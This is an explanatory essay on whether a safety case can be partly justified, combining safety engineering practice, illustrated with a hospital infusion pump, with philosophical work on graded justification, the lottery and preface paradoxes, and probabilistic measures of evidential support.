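# Can a safety case be partly justified? Degrees of confidence in safety arguments

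## What is a safety case, and what about it can come in degrees?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write them, as do makers of military equipment, cars and some medical devices. Since 2024, researchers have also been sketching them for advanced AI models. "Assurance case" is the broader term for an argument of this form about any critical property, such as security. The argument goes to someone who must decide whether the system may enter service. That decision is yes or no, but the strength of the argument often falls somewhere in between. For example, its authors may have dealt with most of the ways the system could fail but still be unsure about a few. Engineers then speak of having more or less confidence in the case. Philosophers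 have a related dispute about whether a belief can be more or less justified.

### From rules to arguments

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The broader shift came in the 1970s, after Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, set up a committee under Lord Robens in May 1970 to review health and safety at work. Its report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in the NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recount the committee's two complaints about rules that prescribe particular precautions. The committee said that employers complied without thinking and so missed chances to reduce risk, and that laws took so long to make that the rules were often out of date before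 they took effect or soon after.

On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea was lost, with 167 deaths. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen proposed a new approach to major accident hazards. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into law. The safety case process made operators responsible for assessing the risks, choosing and installing controls, planning how to manage safety, commissioning independent audits, and revisiting all of this as technology and circumstances changed. Allison (1995), then HSE's head of offshore safety, called the new offshore regime a radical shift from prescription to flexible goal-setting.

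A second reason to ask for an argument is that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in the most dangerous systems. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of airliners. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole service life of an aircraft type, or about one in a billion flight hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about a half. Supporting the aircraft figure by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Most of the confidence has to come from understanding how the system works and how its makers built it, and they set out that understanding in the safety case.

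### What goes into the document, and who judges it

The top claim, which is the argument's conclusion, is that using this system in this setting poses no unacceptable risk. The subclaims below it should together establish it, and they rest on further subclaims until the argument reaches evidence such as test results, analyses or operating records. Each inference, whether from subclaims to the claim above or from evidence to the lowest claims, needs a written reason why the claim follows.

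Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids into a patient at a controlled rate, are one example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new pumps before they go on sale. Its nonbinding guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends that makers present their safety information as a safety case. The top claim is about the pump's safety for its intended users and conditions of use, and the supporting argument covers the causes of each hazard and the evidence that the controls work. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. Without one, a maker who has dealt with every hazard on the list has shown only that the pump is safe from the hazards that were identified.

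Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish two kinds of claim at the bottom of the structure, where evidence comes in. A test report supports a claim about something measured, in this case that the alarm sounded in all 500 simulated blockages. The argument needs a claim about something useful, namely that the alarm will sound when a line blocks on a ward. The step from the first claim to the second is easy to overlook, and much can go wrong in it.

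Developers write the safety case, and assessors, who may be regulators, customers or third parties, judge it. Assessors do not rebuild the argument, though they may commission their own analyses. The FDA also checks arguments against data from pumps already on the market. Somebody must also answer for the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues describe this "risk owner" as the person or body who decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

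### Reasons for doubt

Safety engineers borrow the word "defeater" from philosophy for a reason to doubt an argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, explain three kinds with an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, for example that Harry has renounced his citizenship. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the premise is false, for example that Harry was born in London, though he may well still be British. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premise, even if the premise is true. For example, if both of Harry's parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, being born there would not have made him British, although he could have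 become a citizen later.

The same three attacks apply to a safety argument for an infusion pump. Its maker argues that drug will never run unchecked into a patient because the valve held in every bench test. A report that this happened on a ward rebuts the claim. Finding that the test log belongs to an earlier valve undermines the evidence. The argument is undercut if the tests were genuine but the technicians kept the pump level with the infusion site, because a pump placed much higher can let drug flow in by gravity.

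Once someone raises a defeater, the developers can show that it is false, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. If they submit the case without doing either, the defeater becomes a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt only if the developers show that the likelihood of having misjudged it, combined with the worst possible consequence, is below a threshold of concern. The number of doubts also matters. If an automated check of the software leaves proof obligations that only a human reviewer can settle, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten might be tolerable and a hundred not.

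Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. Suppose a pump's battery fails at random, at a rate well known from years of records. The uncertainty about when it will fail is aleatoric. If the maker has just changed suppliers and does not know whether the old rate still holds, that uncertainty is epistemic. Studying the new batteries would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but would not make the batteries last longer.

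### Four meanings of "partly justified"

Suppose a manufacturer submits a safety case for a hospital pump, and its engineers have listed ten failure possibilities, meaning ways the top claim could be false. The kinds of hazard come from the FDA's tables. The engineers have ruled out eight: air in the line, a blockage without an alarm, free flow through a broken valve, backward flow, a battery that dies without warning, overheating, a software error that corrupts the dose command, and a chemical reaction between the drug and the pump's materials. They have not ruled out that electromagnetic interference from nearby equipment might disrupt the pump, or that a nurse might press a key twice and program the wrong dose. An engineer who calls this case "partly justified" could mean any of four things.

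"Partly justified" may mean that the work is unfinished. For example, the interference tests are booked for next month, and nobody has yet watched nurses use the keypad. Bloomfield and Rushby want such gaps closed before anyone quantifies confidence in the argument. Others leave them open on purpose. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, promotes safety case "sketches", which set out the arguments and evidence its researchers expect to need for AI models more advanced than today's.

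Alternatively, all the planned work may be done, but the evidence only partly supports the claim. Suppose the maker watched thirty nurses program the pump once each and saw no double strike. If one nurse in fifty makes that mistake, a trial of this size would still find no double strikes more than half the time, so the result does little to rule out that error rate. One way to measure this support, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, where a ratio of one means the evidence gives no support.

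Confidence, by contrast, belongs to the assessor. It is the probability he or she gives to the claim, and doubt is one minus that number. If the evidence is nine times likelier when the claim is true than when it is false, an assessor who began at 0.5 should end at 0.9. A colleague who reads the same file but began at 0.9, because the maker's earlier pumps did well, should end at almost 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about the extreme case, in which an assessor's confidence is high almost entirely because it was high before the evidence came in.

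Finally, the claim itself may allow some chance of failure. "No unacceptable risk" does so vaguely. A maker could instead claim, more precisely, that a double-struck key sends a wrong dose to a patient at most once in a million infusions. Even if the maker established that claim beyond reasonable dispute, a patient could still very occasionally get the wrong dose. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of probability internal, because it is part of what the argument is meant to prove, and they call the assessor's confidence in the finished argument external. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty might be stated in the claim and epistemic uncertainty left to the confidence assessment.

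These four can vary independently. If the pump has passed its interference tests but no one has written the step from the results to the subclaim, the case is unfinished, even though the evidence is as strong as it will ever be and an assessor who reads the raw results may be quite sure of the subclaim. The study of thirty nurses is complete but gives only weak support, yet an assessor who already trusted the keypad is still nearly certain. A sceptic would be less confident, given the same work, evidence and claim. The chance of failure stated in the claim can also vary on its own. An assessor might be 99% confident, after a long ward trial, that one keypad causes at most one wrong dose in a thousand infusions, and 99% confident, after a far longer trial, that another causes at most one in a million. The claim that the software contains no command able to open the valve includes no probability,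 but an assessor may still be only 70% confident in it.

In practice the four tend to change together, which is probably why people confuse them. Finishing a test usually adds support, and added support usually raises confidence. The wording of the claim is an exception. Given the same evidence, nobody should be less confident of "at most one wrong dose in a thousand" than of "at most one in a million", because whatever makes the stricter claim true also makes the looser one true. So a maker can get a higher confidence figure by making a weaker claim, and a reader who sees only the figure will not notice.

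"Eight out of ten" could be a count of progress or a grade of confidence. It is literally a count, but Goodenough and colleagues propose treating such counts as grades of confidence. They call the grade a "Baconian probability", after Francis Bacon, but say it is not an ordinary probability, so eight out of ten does not mean an 80% chance that the claim is true. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, says that knowing a system is safe would take omniscience, so people have to settle for justified belief, and someone must say how much justification is adequate. With two possibilities left, the pump's safety case might partly justify its top claim. It might instead fully justify a weaker claim, such as that the pump is safe on wards with no strong transmitters nearby and a second nurse checking every dose. Or it might justify nothing yet, because an argument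 with a known gap does not reach its conclusion, even if the gap is small.

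## Can a belief be partly justified?

Ruling out eight of the ten ways a pump could fail can partly justify the claim that it is safe only if justification comes in degrees. Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, assume that it does. They would say, for example, that we are more justified in believing that the Earth is round than that a comet wiped out the dinosaurs. But their theories usually address the yes-or-no question of what it takes for a belief to be justified at all. Hawthorne and Logins (2020) point out in *Graded epistemic justification* that few epistemologists have asked how degrees of justification relate to this yes-or-no kind. Assessors of safety cases need an answer, because the support for a claim can be stronger or weaker, but they have to either accept the claim or reject it.

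### How people use the word

Linguists call an adjective gradable if things can have the property it names to a greater or lesser extent. "Heavy" is gradable, but "atomic" is not, because one bomb can't be more atomic than another. Hawthorne and Logins apply three standard tests to "justified", using examples from news sites and blogs. The word works in comparisons, as when a football reporter called a red card "as justified as the challenge was futile and brainless", and after "how", as when another reporter asked how justified some fans' fears had been. It also takes modifiers such as "completely" and "absolutely". So "justified" is gradable, though "slightly justified" and "almost justified" sound odd to Hawthorne and Logins. It also fits poorly in numerical comparisons. Their web search found 61,300 uses of "twice as confident" and six of "twice as justified".

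Passing these tests does not show that a scale is part of a word's meaning. When people call one pond "more circular" than another, they mean that it is closer to being a circle. They can learn what a circle is without a scale of circularity, but they can't understand "tall" without some grasp of height. Hawthorne and Logins suspect that "justified" is more like "circular". If so, "more justified" means "closer to being justified", and the better of two safety cases may still not justify its claim.

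They also expect people to rank beliefs differently from one conversation to the next. One person might count the faults in two beliefs to decide which is closer to being faultless, while another might weigh how serious the faults are. If the safety case for one pump leaves two minor doubts and the case for another leaves a single grave one, the meaning of "more justified" does not settle which case is better.

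### Tall, wet and full

Gradable adjectives differ in how much of a property a thing must have before the unmodified word applies. *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005) distinguishes three kinds. "Tall" is a relative adjective, because the height that counts as tall depends on whether we are discussing children or basketball players. "Wet" has a minimum standard, so a table with any water on it is wet. "Full" has a maximum standard, so strictly speaking a glass is full only when it can hold no more.

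These standards affect whether a partly justified safety claim counts as justified. If "justified" works like "wet", it does, just as a partially wet table is wet, and the pump's maker could have stopped after ruling out the first failure possibility. If it works like "full", the two remaining possibilities are enough to leave the claim unjustified, just as a partially full glass is not full. If it works like "tall", the answer depends on the threshold in that context, and eight out of ten might be enough in one hospital but not in another.

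Hawthorne and Logins find that "justified" mostly behaves like "full" rather than "tall". People say "completely justified" but never "completely tall". A belief that is not justified is unjustified, whereas someone who is not tall need not be short. It also sounds slightly odd to say that a stockbroker was justified in expecting a crash but could have been more justified. The ordinary speakers they asked tended to find "x is justified and y is more justified" strange, but some epistemologists found nothing wrong with it.

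Siscoe (2021), in *Belief, Rational and Justified*, classes "justified" with adjectives like "tall". In one example, Frank watched his basketball team win and Joe heard about it from a co-worker. Siscoe thinks we can call Joe completely justified in believing that the team won and still say that Frank is even more justified. He also notes that there is no sharp boundary between being justified and not being justified. A scientist who keeps observing black ravens will at some point be justified in believing that all ravens are black, but no single observation makes the difference.

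Siscoe also surveyed 21 English speakers. They read about Bill, whose sapling had a 40% chance of growing to 100 feet, and Jay, whose sapling had a 20% chance. When asked to point to the one who was justified in believing that his tree would reach 100 feet, most chose Bill. Siscoe takes this to show that the threshold for "justified" can move to separate two middling cases, as the threshold for "tall" does when we pick out the tall one of two people of ordinary height. But the question suggests that one of the men is justified, though even Bill's tree will probably not reach 100 feet. A larger repeat of the survey did not reproduce the result. If people did use the word this way, an assessor could call a poor safety case justified merely because it was compared with a worse one.

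"Justified" may have more than one standard. Hawthorne and Logins borrow an example from Kennedy about a car window with adjustable tint. We can say that the glass is almost opaque but still transparent when the tint is nearly at its maximum, and that it is almost transparent but still opaque when the tint is nearly at its minimum. "Transparent" has a minimum standard in the first remark and a maximum standard in the second. If "justified" can shift in the same way, that would explain why speakers' judgements conflict. It would also explain how two engineers could agree on every fact about the pump and still disagree about whether "partly justified" means that it has passed.

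### Is "safe" like "full"?

The top claim of a safety case contains another gradable word, "safe". Kennedy and McNally observe that a treatment can be "completely safe" but not "completely dangerous", and infer that the scale of safety has a top but no bottom. They hold that an adjective whose scale has an endpoint normally takes that endpoint as its standard. This rule implies that only something completely safe is strictly safe, though they do not explicitly apply it to "safe".

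On that reading, "almost safe" entails "not safe". This entailment is weak evidence about "safe", however, because "almost" has much the same effect on other words. A driver who almost stopped, for example, did not stop. Comparisons are a better test. Kennedy and McNally point out that if the floor is drier than the worktop, the worktop is not dry. Most people would accept that inference but reject the parallel one that if trains are safer than airliners, airliners are not safe.

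Defenders of the maximum standard can reply that people use such words loosely. We call a large theatre empty when a few people are in it. *Straight enough* (Ronderos, Noveck and Lossius Falkum, 2025) notes that speakers regularly use "straight" to mean straight enough. On this view, calling airliners safe is strictly false but close enough to the truth to be useful. Dinges (2024) argues that the usual theories of loose talk cannot support this defence, but that an account based on a more recent theory can.

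Safety engineers can avoid the dispute by claiming "no unacceptable risk" instead of complete safety. This standard allows some risk, but a system fails to meet it if its risk is even slightly above the acceptable level.

### The paradox of graded justification

Logins (2023), in *The Paradox of Graded Justification*, argues that, strictly speaking, justification does not come in degrees at all. He begins with three claims that each look plausible but cannot all be true:

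- Justification is an absolute property, like being empty or being straight.
- Justification comes in degrees.
- Absolute properties do not come in degrees.

Logins calls a property "absolute" if whether a thing has it does not depend on what we compare the thing with. For example, we can tell that a box is empty by looking inside, without checking other boxes, whereas whether a child is tall depends on whom we compare the child with.

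Logins calls justification absolute mainly because it is normative. To call a belief justified is to judge it by a standard for how people should think. Many philosophers define a justified belief as one that a person is permitted to hold, and permission does not depend on comparisons. Drivers who want to know whether they may park somewhere read the signs instead of surveying how other people have parked. It also makes little sense to say that one permitted driver is more permitted than another. Logins finds the same pattern in other normative accounts, such as the view that a justified belief is one held for sufficient reasons. Some reasons are weightier than others, but sufficient reasons cannot become "more sufficient". He argues that anyone who denies that justification is absolute will therefore struggle to explain how it can be normative.

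Logins relies on the linguist Heather Burnett's theory of comparison to show that absolute properties lack degrees. On her theory, John is taller than Mary if there is some group relative to which John counts as tall and Mary does not. An absolute word such as "empty" applies to the same things whatever the group, so no group can separate two boxes in this way. Yet people do call one box emptier than another, a linguistic puzzle that Burnett addresses in *A Pragmatic Solution to the Paradox of Absolute Adjectives*. Logins explains her solution as saying that people who use "emptier" are stretching "empty" beyond its strict meaning.

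Logins concludes that we should give up the idea that justification comes in degrees. He compares saying that one belief is more justified than another to saying that France is more hexagonal than Poland. We understand the remark about France, but being hexagonal does not come in degrees. On his view, when we call one belief more justified, we are comparing how close each belief comes to being justified, and we choose a measure of closeness to suit the conversation. He adds that this explains why epistemologists disagree about what degrees of justification are. Some have probability in mind, and others the reliability of the process that produced the belief.

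If Logins is right, the pump's safety case either justifies its top claim or does not, and "partly justified" can only mean "close to justified". The phrase could still be useful. Someone who calls one woman "more pregnant" than another may mean she has been pregnant longer, and the listener will understand. Logins accepts this but says the meaning of such loose talk depends on the speakers' interests. An engineer who calls a case partly justified should therefore explain what they are measuring.

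### Does the paradox hold up?

The claim that absolute properties lack degrees is the easiest to attack. A shirt is wet if it has any water on it, whatever other shirts are like, so being wet is absolute in Logins's sense. But a shirt with five more drops on it than another is, strictly speaking, wetter. Logins admits that this is a serious problem for Burnett's theory, but suggests that a fuller version of the theory might deal with it. He also replies that "justified" at least sometimes works like "full", and that the paradox still arises for those uses.

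The problem returns only for people who accept Burnett's account of "full". On Kennedy and McNally's theory, a gradable adjective assigns each thing a degree, and "fuller" compares two degrees directly. Comparison groups matter only for relative adjectives, where they help to set the threshold. So a glass filled to 90% is literally fuller than one filled to 80%, though neither is full. Logins favours Burnett's approach largely because it does not treat degrees as abstract objects in their own right. That seems a weak reason for denying that one belief can literally be more justified than another.

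One of Logins's examples suggests a different reply. Suppose an area counts as contaminated when a Geiger counter shows at least 1.0 microsievert an hour. The level of radiation comes in degrees, but the area either reaches the limit or doesn't. Similarly, "justified" might mean "having enough justification", with only the amount of justification coming in degrees. Logins considers and rejects this reply. He says that "justification" names the property of being justified, just as "tallness" names the property of being tall, so justification and being justified are not two separate things. He adds that linguists analyse "tall" and "tall enough" differently.

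This answer seems to be mostly about words. Even if tallness is just being tall, people still have heights. We could reserve "justified" for the verdict and call the graded quantity "support", and the paradox would not count against degrees of support. Logins himself allows that probability and reliability come in degrees.

Some philosophers reject degrees of justification for a different reason. Jonathan Sutton (2007), whom Hawthorne and Logins quote, holds that a belief is justified only if the person knows it to be true. Since he thinks knowledge does not come in degrees, he calls the idea that one justified belief can be more justified than another "strictly speaking, nonsense". Hawthorne and Logins think this goes too far, because we can always understand "more justified" as "closer to being justified". Pallagrosi (2024), in *Knowledge Comes in Degrees*, denies that knowledge is all-or-nothing.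 He starts from the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. If justification is part of knowledge and can be better or worse, it is natural to think that knowledge can be too. Someone who agrees with Logins would reject that starting point.

Sutton's view that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge would also be awkward for safety engineers. Nobody can know something false, so if a pump turned out to be unsafe, its assessors would never have been justified in believing it safe, however good their evidence was. And Rushby's advice to settle for justified belief instead of knowledge would make no sense.

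### A threshold, and what sets it

As a compromise, many epistemologists hold that support for a belief comes in degrees, but that the belief is justified outright once its support reaches a threshold. They disagree about whether to measure support by probability, by how well the person's beliefs fit together, or by something else. In each case, if *s* is the support for a claim and *t* is the threshold, the claim is justified when *s* is at least *t*.

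"Partly justified" could then describe a case that falls below the threshold and should fail, or one that meets it and should pass. The pump's case might have some support but not yet enough to justify its top claim. Or it might have enough to justify the claim despite the two residual doubts, and still be open to improvement.

The threshold also applies only to the available support. Hawthorne and Logins note that someone can have excellent evidence for a claim but believe it because of a bad argument. Suppose the file contains good test results, but an assessor approves the pump because its maker is famous. The evidence may justify the claim, but the assessor's belief is still badly founded.

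If the threshold for "justified" is at the very top of the scale, hardly any safety claim will be justified, while if it is just above zero, almost any test result will be enough. In *High Standards*, Väyrynen (2026) argues that "rational" and "good" in its moral sense have demanding standards that fall short of perfection. If the same is true of "justified", a few small doubts need not defeat a claim, but a merely respectable amount of evidence will not establish it. The boundary is still vague, as with the scientist's ravens, so a regulator who needs a precise cutoff has to stipulate one.

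The stakes may also affect the threshold. Siscoe cites several philosophers who think that people need better evidence to be justified in a belief when more depends on it. Among them are Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who hold that whether a belief is justified depends partly on whether the person can act on it, given the stakes. Suppose a hospital wants to use the same pump for saline and for a powerful heart drug that could kill in a small overdose. The same evidence that the pump gives the right dose might justify a nurse in believing that it will do so with saline, but not with the drug.

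Others would say that the nurse is equally justified in both beliefs, and that the stakes only affect what it is reasonable to do. If the stakes affected justification itself, a records clerk could be justified in believing that the pump will give the right dose of the heart drug, while a nurse who has read the same file but is about to connect the pump to a patient is not. Fantl and McGrath can accept this odd result, because they tie justified belief to what a person can safely act on. Their opponents think that two people with the same evidence should be equally justified.

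Stakes can matter even if "justified" has a maximum standard. Siscoe discusses the word "clean", which we apply more strictly to a surgical instrument than to a kitchen knife. He thinks that "clean" means completely clean in both cases, but that our purposes determine how much dirt we can overlook. If "justified" works the same way, how the hospital will use the pump determines how many remaining doubts an assessor can overlook.

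The disagreement makes little difference to the hospital's decision, because on either view it should want stronger evidence before using the pump with the heart drug than with saline. It makes more difference to how assessors should report their findings. If the threshold rises with the stakes, "not justified" might mean that the evidence is poor, or that it is good but the use is dangerous. Likewise, "justified" might reflect a low threshold more than strong evidence. A hospital might read that a pump's safety claim was "justified" and use the pump to give a patient the heart drug, when the assessors had only considered saline. Assessors can avoid both misunderstandings by stating the level of support, the threshold and the intended use separately.

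## Is a high probability of safety enough for justification?

If a belief is justified once its support reaches a threshold, we still need to know what counts as support. The simplest answer is that a belief is justified when it is probable enough given the evidence. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, credit John Locke with the basic idea that belief is a sufficiently high degree of confidence, and Richard Foley with developing it. The thesis would suit safety engineers. A regulator could set the threshold at 99%, assessors could estimate the probability that the system is safe, and the case would pass if the estimate reached the threshold. Two puzzles from the 1960s suggest that justification can't be that simple.

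### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Ticket 1 has a 99% chance of losing, so if the threshold is 99% or lower, we are justified in believing that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If we may join justified beliefs together, we are also justified in believing that all 100 tickets will lose, even though we know that one of them will win.

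In David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox, an author has checked every sentence of a long book and believes each one. She also knows that books like hers nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

A safety case is rather like the author's book. Suppose a pump's maker lists 100 hazards, and an assessor is 99% sure that each one is closed, meaning that the controls deal with it. Suppose also that the 100 claims are independent, so a mistake about one hazard doesn't change the probability of a mistake about another. The probability that all 100 hazards are closed is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Every subclaim meets a 99% threshold, but the top claim requires all of them to be true, and at least one is probably false.

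The figure of 37% depends on the analyses' errors being independent. If all 100 analyses relied on the same simulator, a fault in it might make them all wrong together, and the probability that every hazard is closed could be as high as 99%. At the other extreme, if the assessor knew that exactly one analysis was wrong but not which one, as with 100 lottery tickets of which one must win, that probability would be zero.

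### Replies to the paradoxes

Kyburg himself replied that joining justified beliefs does not always produce a justified belief. On this view, the assessor is justified in believing that each hazard is closed, but not that all of them are. This is a serious problem for a safety case, because its argument joins claims at almost every step. When Bloomfield and Rushby assess an argument's logic, for example, they treat the subclaims below a claim as a conjunction, so every subclaim must be true. If Kyburg is right, an argument can have justified subclaims and valid steps and still not justify its top claim.

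But anyone who keeps the Lockean thesis has to restrict joining. In *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism*, a review of a book by the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, Schupbach (2018) describes Shogenji's argument that any claim would otherwise count as justified. In the lottery, for example, the statement "either this pump is safe or ticket 1 will lose" is at least 99% probable, whatever the pump is like, and so is the matching statement about each of the other tickets. Since one ticket will win, the 100 statements can all be true only if the pump is safe. Someone who may join them freely can therefore "justify" the claim that any pump is safe without examining it.

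Neiva and Marks (2019), in *Justificação, probabilidade e independência*, propose that we may join two justified beliefs only when the doubts about them add up to no more than the doubt that the threshold tolerates. The rule extends to longer lists. With a threshold of 90%, the total doubt may be at most 10%. One hundred hazards with a doubt of 1% each add up to 100% and fail, but with a doubt of 0.1% each they would just pass. The rule doesn't need to assume independence, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Engineers have other formulas for combining confidence in subclaims, which make more use of the relations between them.

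A second reply is to raise the threshold. To be 99% sure that all 100 hazards are closed, the assessor would have to be about 99.99% sure of each. That is a sensible demand if she can meet it, but the paradox returns when there are more subclaims. With 10,000 independent subclaims at 99.99%, the probability that all of them are true is back to 37%. Similarly, for any threshold below 100%, there is a lottery large enough that each ticket's probability of losing meets it. Hawthorne and Bovens use versions of the two paradoxes to work out how belief relates to confidence. For instance, if someone believes that a given ticket will lose when there are 100 tickets, but not when there are 50, their threshold is between 98% and 99%.

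Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory instead requires, roughly, that anything we believe stay more probable than not whatever we learn, as long as what we learn is compatible with our beliefs. This explains what is wrong with believing that ticket 1 will lose. If we learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, the probability that ticket 1 will lose would drop to a half. The theory lets people combine their beliefs freely, but it permits fewer beliefs.

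*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life because it permits too few beliefs. The 100 hazards illustrate the problem. Suppose the assessor believes that hazard 1 is closed and has no firm view about the rest. She might learn that either hazard 1 is open or the other 99 are all open. The second alternative is so improbable that she would become almost certain that hazard 1 is open, so by Leitgeb's standard she should not have believed that it was closed. If she distinguishes every combination of open and closed hazards, the most she may believe is that at least one hazard is closed. Leitgeb can reply that what we may believe depends on the question we are asking. If the assessor asks only about hazard 1, a 99% probability that it is closed is enough for belief. But whoever decides whether to use the pump has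 to ask about all 100 hazards at once.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a milder standard of the same kind. They want justification to be indefeasible, which means that no credible new information would overturn it. A report that "either hazard 1 is open or all the others are" would not count, because the assessor is unlikely to receive one. But a report that at least one hazard is open would be credible, since the assessor's own figures make it 63% likely. The pump's top claim therefore fails this standard too.

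### What one percentage leaves out

A high probability can also mislead when there is only one claim to consider. The posterior probability of a claim *C* given the evidence *E*, written P(*C* | *E*), depends on both the evidence and the prior, which is the probability the claim had before the evidence came in. Neiva and Marks give the example of a disease that about one person in 1,000 has. A blood test comes back positive for 99% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive is still about 91% likely to be healthy, because so many more people are healthy to begin with. With a threshold of 90%, the Lockean thesis implies that this person is justified in believing that she is healthy, though her test result is evidence that she is ill.

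Neiva and Marks therefore add a condition: the evidence must also raise the probability of the claim. This excludes evidence that points the wrong way, but it admits evidence that hardly helps. To find out how much it helps, we need to know how well it discriminates between the claim's being true and its being false. Good's measure of this is the logarithm of the ratio that he and Turing used in their codebreaking, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

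log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not-*C*) ]

Because the score is a logarithm, the scores of independent pieces of evidence can be added together. The evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio itself. In the medical example, a positive result is 99 times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is healthy, so it cuts the odds on being healthy from 999:1 to about 10:1.

Evidence that fits a claim can count against it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, retell Good's example about the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random, and it is a black raven. That is about ten times as likely in the second world, so we should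 become less confident that all ravens are black. Similarly, a clean test report supports a safety claim only if an unsafe system would have been less likely to produce one.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that further evidence helps most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. After many successful tests, another success is unsurprising, so developers may learn more from static analysis, which examines the program without running it.

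Good's measure is one of many, and they sometimes rank the same evidence differently. Atkinson (2009), in *Confirmation and justification. A commentary on Shogenji's measure*, gives several examples. In one, the evidence raises the probability of a claim from 1/4 to 1/2, and in another it raises it from 1/32 to 1/8. Rudolf Carnap proposed a measure that subtracts the prior from the posterior. The first claim gains more by that measure, at 25 percentage points against 9, but the second gains more by Good's, because its likelihood ratio is 4.4 against 3. Bloomfield and Rushby are not very worried by such disagreements, since assessors usually want strong evidence, and the measures are likely to agree when the evidence is strong.

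Neither the posterior nor the likelihood ratio measures how much of the relevant evidence anyone has looked at. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of the evidence. Grigorova and Maibaum's *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight* quotes a passage in which he compares the "absolute amounts of relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance". People also use "weight of evidence" for Good's measure, which causes some confusion, but Keynes meant the amount of relevant evidence, whether it supports a claim or counts against it.

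Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the next battery of one type will last a full shift, because she has a good impression of the supplier. She is equally confident about a second type, because 450 of the 500 she tested lasted that long. If the next three batteries of each type fail, she should lose much of her confidence in the first type but hardly any in the second. More testing always adds weight in Keynes's sense, even when bad results lower the assessor's confidence. Grigorova and Maibaum recommend reporting weight separately alongside other measures of confidence. They would base it on how many of the relevant tests the developers have and have not carried out.

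### Shogenji's measure of justification

A single number might still serve as a grade of justification if it took account of both the prior and the posterior. Shogenji (2009), in *The degree of epistemic justification and the conjunction fallacy*, proposes one. He starts from the idea that we want to gain true beliefs as well as avoid false ones. Someone who cared only about avoiding false beliefs would believe almost nothing. A specific claim is riskier than a vague one, but it carries more information if it is true, so Shogenji thinks it can be just as worthy of acceptance at a lower probability. He measures the degree of justification as follows:

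*J* = 1 − log P(*C* | *E*) / log P(*C*)

*J* is 1 if the evidence makes the claim certain, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the claim less probable. Shogenji explains it as the share of a claim's information that the evidence supplies. For example, a claim with a prior of 1/8 carries three bits of information, because halving 1 three times gives 1/8. Evidence that raises its probability to 1/2 supplies two of those bits, so *J* is 2/3.

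This deals with the lottery. Before the draw, our only evidence about ticket 1 is the rules and the number of tickets, so *J* for the claim that it will lose is zero, however many tickets there are. Other philosophers respond to such cases more radically, by grading justification by something other than probability, such as how abnormal it would be for the belief to be false.

Shogenji also requires that if independent claims each have a degree of justification above some threshold, their conjunction does too. He and Atkinson both prove that any measure that meets this requirement, and that rises with the posterior and falls with the prior, ranks cases in the same order as *J*.

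According to all the earlier replies to the preface paradox, the pump's top claim is not justified if its probability is 37%. Under this requirement, however, it can be as well justified as each of its subclaims. Suppose each of the 100 hazards had a 50% chance of being closed before the evidence came in and a 99% chance afterwards. *J* is then about 0.99 for each subclaim, and exactly the same for the claim that all 100 hazards are closed. Shogenji accepts results of this kind. He says we should be less confident in the conjunction than in any of its parts, but we are no less justified in accepting it, because the greater risk of error comes with a greater potential gain in truth.

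Neiva and Marks see no reason why justification should be preserved when we join independent claims. Each additional claim brings another chance of being wrong, and they think a measure of justification should reflect this. For safety cases the objection seems decisive. A hospital gets no benefit from the boldness of the claim that all 100 hazards are closed, and its patients may be hurt if the claim is false. Shogenji himself says that calculations of expected benefit should use confidence, not *J*. His measure may be a good guide to which claims are worth adding to our beliefs, but that is not what a regulator has to decide.

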